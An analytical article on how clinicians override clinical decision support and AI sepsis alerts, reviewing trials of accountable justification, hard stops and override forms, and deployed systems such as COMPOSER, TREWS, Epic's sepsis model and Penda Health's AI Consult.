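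Chart reviews are slow, so they usually cover a few hundred overrides out of thousands or millions, and they depend on what clinicians wrote down. They also need some accepted alerts for comparison. According to EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates*, users of one newly installed record system overrode every alert about drugs and kidney disease. Reviewers could still judge each override, but they could not tell whether clinicians were picking out the alerts that deserved rejection.

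Neither method helps much in finding alerts that should have fired but didn't. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that such failures are particularly difficult to detect. The carvedilol fault came to light because the drug was missing from a list of beta blockers, which produced false alarms and an annoyed comment. If someone had instead added a drug that was not a beta blocker to the list, the alert would have stopped firing for patients taking that drug. The log would have shown slightly fewer firings, and clinicians would have had no alert to override for those patients.

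## Experiments on asking clinicians to justify an override

Asking clinicians to justify an override can change their decision, although chart reviewers treat the reason as a record of a decision already made. Wright and colleagues list four purposes for collecting reasons: to document that the clinician knew of the risk, to inform the pharmacy, to influence the clinician, and to gather data for improving alerts. The last two can conflict. If the request leads some clinicians to accept an alert they would otherwise have rejected, the log won't include their objections, and the override rate will fall even though the threshold is no better.

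### Justifications that colleagues can read

The best-known experiment is a 2016 trial by Daniella Meeker and colleagues on antibiotics for acute respiratory infections, such as colds and bronchitis. As Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) describes, the researchers randomised whole primary care practices, 47 of them in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians. For 18 months, each practice received none, one, two or all three of these:

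- Suggested alternatives: the software proposed treatments other than antibiotics.
- Accountable justification: clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic had to write a reason, which went into the patient's record.
- Peer comparison: clinicians received emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the "top performers".

All the clinicians, including those in the control group, also received education on the prescribing guidelines. The researchers followed the practices for 12 months after the interventions ended.

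| Group | Inappropriate prescribing at the start of follow-up | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The trial found that accountable justification and peer comparison worked, but did not find that suggested alternatives did. A year later, only peer comparison had a detectable effect. The gap between the justification group and the control group had shrunk from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the researchers' explanation that peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image, whereas the justifications relied on prompts in the record.

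The prompt seems to have changed what clinicians did more than what they believed. If they would have prescribed at roughly the final rate of 10.2% without a prompt, it prevented about 40% of those prescriptions while it was running, and the log would contain no reasons for them.

For these infections that was almost certainly good, because the trial counted only prescriptions that guidelines advise against. But at the Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, Epic's recommended threshold for sepsis alerts produced six false alerts for each true one, so a prompt that simply made clinicians accept more of these alerts would mostly make them accept false ones.

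Clinicians who are asked to justify an override often write justifications that are too short to judge. In *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022) examined three pilot studies at a Chicago health system in 2019. The alerts concerned opioids, drugs that are risky for older adults, and unnecessary urine and prostate cancer tests in older people. A clinician could cancel the order or write a justification that other clinicians would see. If the clinician left the box empty, the software noted in the record that no justification was given.

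Clinicians wrote a justification in 64% of encounters and left the embarrassing default in place in the rest. The 560 justifications came from 50 clinicians and averaged 29 characters, about the length of "acute pain, short course". Most named a diagnosis or symptom, gave context such as earlier treatments that had failed, or mentioned a discussion with the patient. Three physicians rated 29% of the justifications appropriate, 6% inappropriate and 65% uncertain, and they had to discuss 70% of the entries before settling on a rating.

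The raters did not read the rest of the visit notes, so "uncertain" describes the written reason rather than the decision to override. In the Boston chart reviews, reviewers could usually find a plausible explanation in the notes even when the clinician had typed nothing. A hospital that wants to know whether an override was right should therefore expect to review the chart, even if it requires clinicians to write a reason.

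Some justifications showed that alerts had fired because the patient's list of diagnoses was incomplete. Listing a history of prostate cancer or a specific urinary symptom would have suppressed the testing alerts, but clinicians typed that information into the justification box instead. Brown and colleagues expect such cases to become rarer as clinicians learn that adding the diagnosis avoids the alert. That would improve the data if the diagnoses are accurate, but clinicians could also learn which entries make the prompt go away.

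Visible justifications are probably a poor way to learn about alert thresholds. A clinician who knows that colleagues and perhaps patients will read the text has reason to defend the treatment of this patient, and worries about liability may strengthen that reason. The clinician may therefore write "Has been on for years and stable" rather than "This alert fires at too low a dose", though the second would be far more useful to the team that maintains the alert.

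### A stop that clinicians could barely override

A hard stop blocks an order until the clinician takes some further step, usually a call to the pharmacy. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial their team published in 2010, which tested a nearly hard stop at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin.

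The team randomised 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians. In the control group, pharmacists continued to phone clinicians who ordered both drugs. Clinicians in the other group saw a pop-up stating that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could then call the pharmacist or enter the only permitted reason, which was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems.

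The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times an alert would have fired in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

Each month, the researchers also looked for patients whom the alert might have harmed, and they found four. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, should have received it to prevent infection but never did. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The charts showed no infection or clot that the late or missed treatment could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the four cases serious enough to end the trial early.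 The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the control group.

The delays affected four of the 52 patients in the hard-stop group who had triggered an alert, or about one in 13. It is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers did not establish how many bleeds it prevented. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. But it highlights this trial for its delays, along with another study in which surgical infections rose after an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery.

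Someone relying on the override log would have had almost no warning of the delays. Clinicians used the permitted reason for only seven alerts, and anyone reading those seven entries would probably have concluded that the alert was working well. The researchers discovered the delays by reviewing patients' care every month.

Writing a sentence for colleagues to read, or phoning a pharmacist, can evidently make clinicians reconsider, but smaller obstacles may hardly affect their decisions. In Wright and colleagues' survey of drug interaction alerts, clinicians at the two sites that required a coded reason overrode 93% and 90% of alerts. At the eight sites where reasons were optional, the combined rate was about 90%. These figures give no sign that choosing a reason from a list makes clinicians reconsider, although the sites were not randomised and had different alerts.

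### Lists that fit the alert

A hospital that wants to learn why clinicians override alerts, more than to influence their decisions, can make the reasons easier to choose. Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues (2015), in *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts*, tested lists of reasons tailored to allergy, dose and drug interaction alerts. Twenty-two clinicians used both a tailored list and a general one, in random order, and responded to 1,829 alerts that required a reason.

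The researchers called a reason appropriate if it fitted the type of alert. Clinicians gave appropriate reasons more often with the tailored list, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain. Some typed answers only acknowledged the alert. The overall result held whether the researchers counted these answers as appropriate, counted them as inappropriate or left them out. But among clinicians who had started with the general list, the improvement was no longer clear when these answers counted as inappropriate.

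Tailoring the list removes options that make no sense for the alert, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. That improvement doesn't show that the reasons were true. Clinicians also typed free text more often with the tailored list, which is more surprising and could be useful. They entered nonsense about equally often with either list, so a better list doesn't seem to help when people are only trying to close the window.

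Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, had 20 prescribers work through simulated orders with an old and a new override form. The new form replaced free text with a menu, and the typical prescriber gave three more clinically appropriate reasons with it. The researchers also changed the timing and navigation, so the menu may not explain all of the improvement. Five prescribers had trouble finding the new form at first, and three thought they could not override the alert. On a real ward, those three might have abandoned orders their patients needed, and the log would have recorded them as agreeing with the alert.

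Neither experiment tested whether better reasons help anyone find a misplaced threshold.

### Justifying a response to AI advice

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomised whether clinicians who use a deployed model must justify their overrides. The closest evidence comes from other tasks and other people, and it suggests that the effect of requiring a justification depends on which responses require the effort.

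In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a requirement to justify both accepting and rejecting AI suggestions. Students in a data science course at an American university wrote a short research proposal, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions. The researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. One flawed suggestion relied on an invented theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. The main comparison involved 129 students. Some only had to accept or reject each suggestion, and the others also had to justify every choice in writing.

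| | No justification | Justification for every choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

Students who had to justify their choices rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. Because half of the suggestions were flawed, this raised their overall rejection rate from about 27% to 37%. A hospital that saw its override rate rise by ten points after changing its override form might easily conclude that the change had failed.

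The students' written justifications were often superficial, and some revealed gaps in their knowledge. Tao and colleagues note that they can't tell from their design why the requirement helped. It may have worked mainly by making students pause, in which case a prompt could improve decisions and still collect poor reasons. Students revising a proposal also have far more time than a nurse who receives several alerts in a shift, and half of the advice they received was deliberately wrong, unlike the advice in most clinical alerts.

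Effort had the opposite effect when only corrections required it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had already labelled. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Many hospitals also make corrections take more work, since clinicians can accept an alert with one click but must also give a reason to override it.

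Participants who were more sceptical of AI corrected more labels, including some that were already right, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer mistakes. This balance depends on how often the system is wrong, so the same scepticism could make decisions worse for an alert that is nearly always right.

*SimClinician* (2025) simulated psychologists working with an AI system on mental health diagnoses. Adding a confirmation step to overrides consistently raised acceptance of the system's advice and slowed decisions slightly. The simulation is meant for adjusting such steps before real clinicians encounter them. Its result shows what could happen, but higher acceptance is an improvement only when the system's advice is better than the clinician's judgement.

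Giving people a reason to care about accuracy may work better than making it harder to disagree with the AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants could earn money for correct answers. Among participants who had AI advice, the money made them more likely to override it and to be right. In one experiment, the 853 participants could not choose whether to see the advice. Telling clinicians later which patients turned out to have sepsis might provide some of the same motivation without paying them for correct overrides, which would be a strange policy.

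### When a falling override rate means deference

An override rate does not show whether clinicians who accepted the AI's advice were persuaded by it or gave up on overriding it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice. Requiring clinicians to give a reason for an override could reduce under-reliance, increase over-reliance, or do both, and the override rate would fall in each case.

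The invented hospital had 500 sepsis alerts with scores from 0.20 to 0.30. Clinicians overrode 400 of them, and 64 of the 500 patients had sepsis. This example assumes that clinicians overrode the alerts for 40 of those 64. The hospital then requires a typed reason for each override, and clinicians override only 350 of the next 500 alerts, which are for a similar group of patients. The table gives two possible explanations for the drop.

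| | Before | After, if clinicians defer | After, if clinicians reconsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts overridden | 400 | 350 | 350 |
| Overridden alerts for patients with sepsis | 40 | 35 | 20 |
| Accepted alerts for patients without sepsis | 76 | 121 | 106 |

If clinicians defer, they accept 50 more alerts roughly at random. Five concern patients with sepsis and 45 do not. The hospital treats four false alarms as cancelling the benefit of one true alert, so the 45 false alarms cancel the benefit of about 11 true alerts, and the new form does more harm than good. If clinicians reconsider, they accept 20 more true alerts and 30 more false ones, which is a clear gain. The override rate falls from 80% to 70% in both cases.

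A clinician may also accept the alert on the screen and then do nothing. In the San Diego emergency departments, "will notify MD immediately" takes one click, and a nurse who doubts the alert could choose it to avoid an argument. Requiring a reason for the other answers would make this answer more tempting. Clinicians in the Boston practices often failed to order the monitoring they had promised, so a hospital should check whether the promised call, blood test or treatment followed.

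*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a better measure than the override rate. For cases where a person's initial decision differed from the AI system's recommendation, it calculates how often the person switched to the recommendation, separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. A hospital could approximate this by having nurses record, before the alert appears, whether they suspect an infection. A new form for justifying overrides is helping if it makes nurses switch more often for true alerts but not for false ones. If they switch more often for both, the form is at least partly making them defer to the alerts.

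When there is no initial decision, the same paper uses a control group that received no AI advice to estimate switching. Silent alerts could provide such a group. The estimate would be rougher because it compares different clinicians or different patients, but clinicians would not have to fill in an extra field.

### Asking less often, and asking about acceptances

Requesting a reason after a random one in ten overrides would reduce the pressure to accept alerts. If giving a reason takes ten seconds, the average time falls to one second per override. The software should save the clinician's decision before displaying the request. Otherwise, the clinician can avoid it by going back and accepting the alert. The log should also record which overrides led to a request, so that an analyst can distinguish unanswered requests from overrides without one.

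Sampling makes the counts less precise. If 15 of the invented hospital's 40 sampled reasons mentioned a chronic condition, the true number among all 400 overrides could plausibly be from 90 to 210. If wrong data caused only eight of the 400, the sample would include none of them about 43% of the time. An optional comment box on every alert would let clinicians report such rare problems.

Even with sampling, only clinicians who disagree have to give reasons. A hospital could remove that imbalance by asking about the same share of acceptances, much as Tao and colleagues asked about every choice. The answers would also include information that override reasons lack. "I already suspected sepsis" would mean that a correct alert had added little, and "testing to be safe" would suggest that the clinician accepted the score as grounds for a blood test but perhaps not for antibiotics. Some clinicians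 might admit that they accepted because it was the quickest way to close the alert.

The drawback is that acceptances near the cutoff may be scarce. Asking about one in ten of the hypothetical hospital's 100 acceptances would give only ten reasons. Asking about four in ten would give 40, but accepting would then take more effort on average than overriding, and the bias would reverse. Keeping the rate at one in ten and collecting reasons for four times as long would also give about 40, without reversing the bias.

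Peer comparison had the most lasting effect in the antibiotic trial, and *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* also found relatively consistent benefits from accountability and feedback in trials involving children. Copying this by emailing clinicians their override rates would be a mistake, because the "top performers" would include anyone who accepted every AI recommendation. A fair comparison would need to count both wrong overrides and wrong acceptances, which requires outcome data.

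The surest way to learn how requiring a reason affects overrides is to randomise the requirement. The hospital could require reasons in some wards and not others, and then swap. Detecting a fall in overrides from 80% to 70% would take about 300 alerts in each group, or more if a few clinicians handle most of the alerts. Finding out whether the fall was an improvement would take longer. In the invented example, sepsis affects 10% of overridden patients if clinicians defer and about 6% if they reconsider. Distinguishing those figures reliably would take roughly 600 overrides per group, each with a known outcome. A hospital too small for this can at least record the date of every change to its form and avoid treating a later fall in overrides as evidence that its threshold has improved.

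## Deployed AI systems that record reasons

Nurses in the San Diego emergency departments give a coded answer to nearly every COMPOSER alert, and the model's developers have published results from before and after a major change to the alert. This makes COMPOSER a good case for studying what recorded reasons contribute once a learned model is in daily use. Other deployed systems also let clinicians reject an alert, but their developers have mostly learned the clinicians' reasons from meetings, interviews or watching people work.

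### Patients the model declines to score

COMPOSER handles each hour of a patient's data in three stages. It first condenses the data into a shorter set of numbers, using a method meant to handle missing tests and local practices. It then compares those numbers with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If they are too unlike the examples, the software labels that hour "indeterminate" and stops. Otherwise, a neural network calculates the risk score.

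In tests on emergency patients, Shashikumar and colleagues found that COMPOSER rejected 14% to 16% of ordinary hours but only 7% to 10% of hours classed as septic. The filter caused few missed cases, since about 1% of patients with sepsis had every septic hour rejected. COMPOSER also produced 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models, though those models lacked both its first stage and its filter.

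The filter also leaves gaps in the override log. Nurses have no alert to override in an indeterminate hour, so the log has no record of the missing or mistaken blood result that may have caused the rejection. A hospital would have to count indeterminate hours separately. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest tracking their rate weekly or monthly to tell when the model needs updating. They also admit it isn't obvious what a clinician should do about an indeterminate patient, and suggest that the software could recommend more tests when data are missing.

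About half of COMPOSER's false alarms in those tests concerned patients who had another serious problem within 72 hours. Some had an infection without organ failure, some needed a ventilator, and some developed sepsis too late for the alarm to count as correct. The San Diego form has no option for a patient who is very sick but not septic. A nurse could correctly choose "no infection suspected" for someone about to need a ventilator, even though the alert could still have been useful.

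### Antibiotics and deaths in the first five months

The average nurse received only 1.65 COMPOSER alerts a month, and the mix of answers stayed steady over the five months that Boussina and colleagues studied. So nurses were probably not tired of this particular alert.

The San Diego team compared the time from arrival to antibiotics for patients with sepsis, according to how the nurse had responded. Their statistical model used unanswered alerts as the baseline:

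| Nurse's response | Time to antibiotics, compared with an unanswered alert | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No infection suspected" | 13.2 hours shorter | 26.6 hours shorter to 0.1 hours longer |
| "Sepsis treatment/workup in progress" | 19.2 hours shorter | 4.6 to 33.7 hours shorter |
| "Will notify MD immediately" | 20.0 hours shorter | 7.5 to 32.4 hours shorter |

Patients whose alerts went unanswered waited the longest, even longer than patients whose nurses saw no infection. Few alerts went unanswered, so the estimates are rough. Still, a hospital should probably treat a blank response as a warning sign and review some of those charts.

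Boussina and colleagues suggest that calls to physicians may explain how the alert saved lives. The table gives this limited support. Patients whose nurses promised to call a physician received antibiotics less than an hour sooner than patients already being tested or treated. Nurses may also have called about the patients who looked sickest, whom physicians would have treated quickly anyway. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, organ failure and crowding, but it couldn't adjust for how sick patients looked to the nurse.

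The estimate of lives saved needs similar care. The share of patients with sepsis who died in hospital fell from 10.3% before the alert went live to 9.5% afterwards. The team used past trends, the season and the mix of patients to predict that 11.4% would have died without the alert, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. The estimated benefit of about 22 lives in five months comes from the gap between 11.4% and 9.5%.

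More than half of that gap comes from a predicted rise in deaths, and the observed fall of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. The prediction may still be right, because most of the five months were in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But both departments started using the alert at the same time, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Deaths fell significantly at one hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients, but did not change significantly at the other.

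The alert may also have changed who counted as having sepsis. The definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, both of which depend on a clinician suspecting infection. The departments had about 7.2 such patients a day before the alert and 7.9 after it. If the alert led clinicians to treat some milder infections, including those patients would have lowered the death rate even if the alert saved no lives. The typical severity score did not change, which counts against this explanation, and a busy winter could also account for the extra cases.

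The study did not follow patients without sepsis, so it can't show how many received antibiotics they didn't need. It was still an advance, because Boussina and colleagues knew of only one other deep learning sepsis model tested in an emergency department, Duke University's Sepsis Watch, and its developers had not reported effects on patients' health.

Nurses' answers seem to have played little part in adjusting the model. Before launch, physicians reviewed silent alerts as they occurred, and the team changed the algorithm to improve the alerts' timing and accuracy. The team also surveyed nurses about what they needed and revised the alert's design with them. After launch, the team checked sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks and planned to retrain the model if performance fell below preset limits. The published triggers for retraining did not include a rise in "no infection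 suspected" answers.

### A language model that reads the notes

A patient's notes often contain facts that a table of vital signs and blood results lacks, such as a physician's opinion that a fever is due to influenza. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to read those notes when the risk score is uncertain. The new version also replaces the single threshold with two:

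| Risk score | Original COMPOSER | COMPOSER-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.50 | No alert | No alert |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | No alert | Alert only if the notes support it |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | Alert | Alert only if the notes support it |
| Above 0.75 | Alert | Alert |

For scores in the two middle rows, the open-weight language model Mixtral 8x7B searches the notes for signs and symptoms. A formula then ranks sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The software sends an alert only if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

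This fix is more precise than moving one cutoff, and the developers used outcomes to find where to apply it. Between scores of 0.50 and 0.75, the positive predictive value was low and barely rose with the score, so no single cutoff in that range would have separated good alerts from bad ones.

The team ran the new version silently for six weeks in 2024, on 754 emergency visits. Adding the language model left sensitivity at 70.8% but raised the positive predictive value from 25.1% to 58.2%. The 58.2% is probably higher than nurses would see in practice, because the team counted an alert as correct if a patient with sepsis had it ranked among the top five conditions, but counted a false alarm only if a patient without sepsis had it ranked first. Under the alert's own rule, a patient without sepsis could trigger an alert with sepsis ranked third, and the test would not have counted that as a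 false alarm.

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance*, a May 2026 conference abstract, reports nurses' responses to the live version. It compares 2,539 alerts from December 2022 to July 2024 with 1,978 alerts from August 2024 to March 2025. The share of alerts that nurses answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, more than earlier trends would predict. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 minutes to 112, but the difference could be due to chance.

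The alert counts are puzzling. The first period lasted 20 months and the second lasted eight, so alerts rose from about 127 a month to 247. Yet Boussina and colleagues counted 235 a month at the start of the first period, which would leave only about 90 a month for the rest of it. Judging by the silent test, in which the new version caught as many cases with far fewer false alarms, alerts should have dropped by more than half. The unusual way of counting false alarms may explain part of the mismatch.

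The share of alerts that nurses answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% before the improvement to 18–22% after it, but the number of these answers may have risen. If monthly alerts increased from 127 to 247, these answers rose from 32–38 a month to 44–54. If the earlier volume was instead about 235 alerts a month, they fell from 59–71 to 44–54, which would be a clear gain for nurses.

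### Why "no infection suspected" became less common

The new rule would lower the share of these answers even if nurses' attitudes stayed the same. For middling scores, the software now sends an alert only after the notes mention a suspected infection, and a nurse who has read those notes is unlikely to answer that nobody suspects one. This could be an improvement, because the software has stopped sending alerts that nurses would have been right to reject.

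It could also mean that the alert arrives later, because the language model needs a physician's note or an imaging report. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge this possible delay. If a physician has already written "possible pneumonia", the nurse will agree with the alert but may learn nothing from it. The abstract doesn't report how often nurses chose "treatment/workup in progress", which would help show whether this happened.

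Another possibility is that nurses deferred to the new version. Those who heard that it reads the notes may have assumed that it had more information than they did. They could then have promised to call a physician about patients they would previously have considered free of infection.

A chart review by the developers shows that the nurses' answer is only loosely related to sepsis. Two physicians who co-wrote the study reviewed 50 false alarms from COMPOSER-LLM and agreed that 31 of the patients (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The wording in the paper's abstract, "had bacterial infections", is stronger than this finding, because the reviewers judged only whether infection was suspected. In *COMPOSER-LLM*, a post about the work, the developers count these patients as true alerts, which gives an "effective" positive predictive value above 80%.

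Some of these alerts were probably useful, because a suspected infection can be a good reason to examine a patient. But the rule for middling scores already required the language model to find a suspicion of infection, so it is unsurprising that reviewers often found one too. A nurse would be right not to choose "no infection suspected" for those 31 patients, even though the sepsis alert was false. The share of "no infection suspected" answers could therefore fall a long way without the alert getting better at identifying sepsis.

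The San Diego team could separate some of these explanations by looking at scores above 0.75, where both versions send an alert regardless of the notes. The figures in the table are invented and assume that half the alerts in each period scored above 0.75.

| Share answered "no infection suspected" | Before | After, if the filter works | After, if nurses defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores above 0.75 | 15% | 15% | 11% |
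| Lower scores | 40% | 25% | 29% |
| All alerts | 27.5% | 20% | 20% |

The overall fall is the same in the last two columns, but if the filter is responsible, answers to the high-scoring alerts should hardly change. The comparison would be imperfect because, under the old rule, an alert at 0.60 would have put some patients in a silent period that was still running when their score passed 0.75. It would also help to check whether nurses had stopped making correct rejections as well as mistaken ones.

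### TREWS: an alert that waits for visible signs

Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another learned model for sepsis. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report that it produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, but did so within an hour for only 53%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

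After a TREWS alert, a physician or other provider can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information is available. Confirming and dismissing take similar effort, so clinicians have less incentive to accept an alert just to get rid of it. The pause button is also useful as a record because clinicians who can't yet tell whether a patient has sepsis don't have to give a firm answer. On the San Diego form, they would have to pick something else or leave the form.

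Henry and colleagues do not describe a list of reasons for dismissing an alert. Without one, the log would contain about 17,400 evaluated alerts that clinicians did not confirm, with little evidence of whether the score was wrong or the alert came at a bad time.

TREWS nevertheless changed in response to clinicians' objections. It was originally meant to predict sepsis as early as possible, but physicians wanted to examine the patient and see something that supported the warning. The version at the first hospital therefore alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, such as an abnormal blood result. Clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team had asked for this in early feedback. The developers attended staff meetings, met individual users and added a feedback button for questions, so the change seems to have come from conversation rather than from reasons recorded with each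 dismissal.

The conversations showed that clinicians had no way to check the prediction when it arrived. Outcome data alone could easily have led to a different fix. If clinicians had dismissed many early alerts for patients who later developed sepsis, an analyst would have concluded that the score was right and the clinicians were wrong, and might have recommended more training. Waiting for organ dysfunction before alerting gives clinicians something to check but loses some of the warning time, and Henry and colleagues claim only that it "likely contributed" to clinicians' trust.

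The paper is based on interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses at one 285-bed hospital. The clinicians valued being able to adjust the alert's sensitivity to their own setting, though the paper doesn't describe what they changed or what evidence they used. Some also said they would be more willing to act on an early alert if they had once dismissed one for a patient who turned out to have sepsis. A hospital that tells clinicians how their dismissals turned out should include the correct ones, or clinicians will learn only to dismiss fewer alerts.

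### Epic's model: reasons from interviews

*End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) reports why clinicians at the University of Illinois hospital system in Chicago dismissed Epic's sepsis alert. The researchers interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses in late 2023, when the hospital was using the first version of the model.

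Clinicians said they dismissed alerts for these reasons:

- The alert conflicted with their own assessment of the patient.
- Staff were already evaluating the patient for sepsis.
- They were in the middle of something more urgent.
- They weren't part of the team responsible for the patient.

Only the first reason could point to a misplaced threshold, and it could equally point to a bad score. The others concern timing, workload and the recipient.

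Clinicians also found the alerts predictable and unhelpful after surgery. An operation can raise the heart rate and white cell count without infection, so the model may overestimate the risk of sepsis in these patients. As with the invented hospital's dialysis patients, comparing predicted and observed sepsis rates would show whether it does.

The interviews also revealed faults in the screen that would make recorded reasons less reliable. Clinicians couldn't review the chart without leaving the alert, and they couldn't reopen the alert once they had closed it. A clinician who has to answer before looking at the chart can give only a first impression, so the form should stay open, or reopen, to allow an answer after checking. The alert also didn't show clearly why it had fired, which made it hard for nurses to discuss it with doctors.

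Ten interviews cannot show how common each reason is, but they suggest that clinicians' opinions of the alert depend on how often they see it. All five who saw it once a day or less liked it, compared with one of the five who saw it several times a day. If the clinicians who see the alert most often are also the most irritated by it, they will supply most of the reasons in a log.

Response rates vary so much that a hospital should check its own before relying on the reasons clinicians give. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, contrasts TREWS with Epic's model and writes that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023. That figure is second-hand, and the two systems differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they received. But if the figure is roughly right, reasons from the acknowledged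 alerts would be a poor guide to the rest.

### AI Consult: a threshold written in words

Language models can produce advice without calculating a risk score, so their alerts may have no numerical cutoff. AI Consult, a tool at the Penda Health clinics in Kenya, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinical officers' notes. Clinical officers diagnose and treat patients after three years of training and a supervised year of practice.

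In the first version of the tool, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024. Clinicians changed nothing after the advice in 62% of them, although the physicians rated nearly all of the advice as consistent with local guidelines. In 115 consultations, the advice included something potentially harmful, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of these. Follow-up found no patients harmed. The high rate of non-use still wasn't evidence of careful judgement, because clinicians did not reliably ignore the potentially harmful advice.

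The second version runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe its three levels:

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | No concern | A check mark |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that the clinician may open or ignore |
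| Red | Serious safety concern | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge |

Penda's staff set the boundaries between these levels in the language model's instructions, which include examples of red, yellow and green cases. They added examples so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. In early tests, the tool gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The tool's criticisms were reasonable, but fixing every gap would have required clinicians to write far more than they normally did, so Penda made the instructions more lenient.

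This change to the instructions alters the alert threshold even though no number changed, and it is harder to audit than raising a numerical threshold from 0.20 to 0.30. A new example about patient histories might also change how the model treats other omissions. Penda could test for this by running the old and new instructions on the same stored consultations and comparing the colours the model assigns.

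Penda learned what to adjust from online surveys, group discussions and watching clinicians at every clinic. Clinicians explained, for instance, that the tool recommended tests their clinics did not have. Observers noticed that advice often arrived too late because the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. A reason code such as "not useful" would probably not have identified the delay, and clinicians might not have known its cause. Engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds.

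Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but did not have to explain why they rejected it. Penda instead tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which at least one section was still red when the tool last checked it. Korom and colleagues point out that a clinician might leave a visit in red because they never saw the alert, didn't read it or deliberately disagreed. The measure can't distinguish these reasons, though each needs a different response from Penda.

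For comparison, the tool ran silently on the visits of half the clinicians, who did not see its alerts. After the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer visits in red than those without it, so the alerts were hardly changing what they did. Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them mostly good and began coaching clinicians. It also told each clinician their rate of visits left in red and how they ranked among their peers, and the rate fell substantially.

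Such a ranking also rewards clinicians for following bad alerts, though Penda's review makes the ranking easier to defend. The share of visits whose first result was red also fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Clinicians may have learned to give better care, or to write notes that satisfied the tool. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, which supports the explanation that care improved. But they judged care from written notes, so better writing could account for some of the difference.

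A later randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested the tool's effect on patients by comparing 52 clinical officers who had it with 51 who did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

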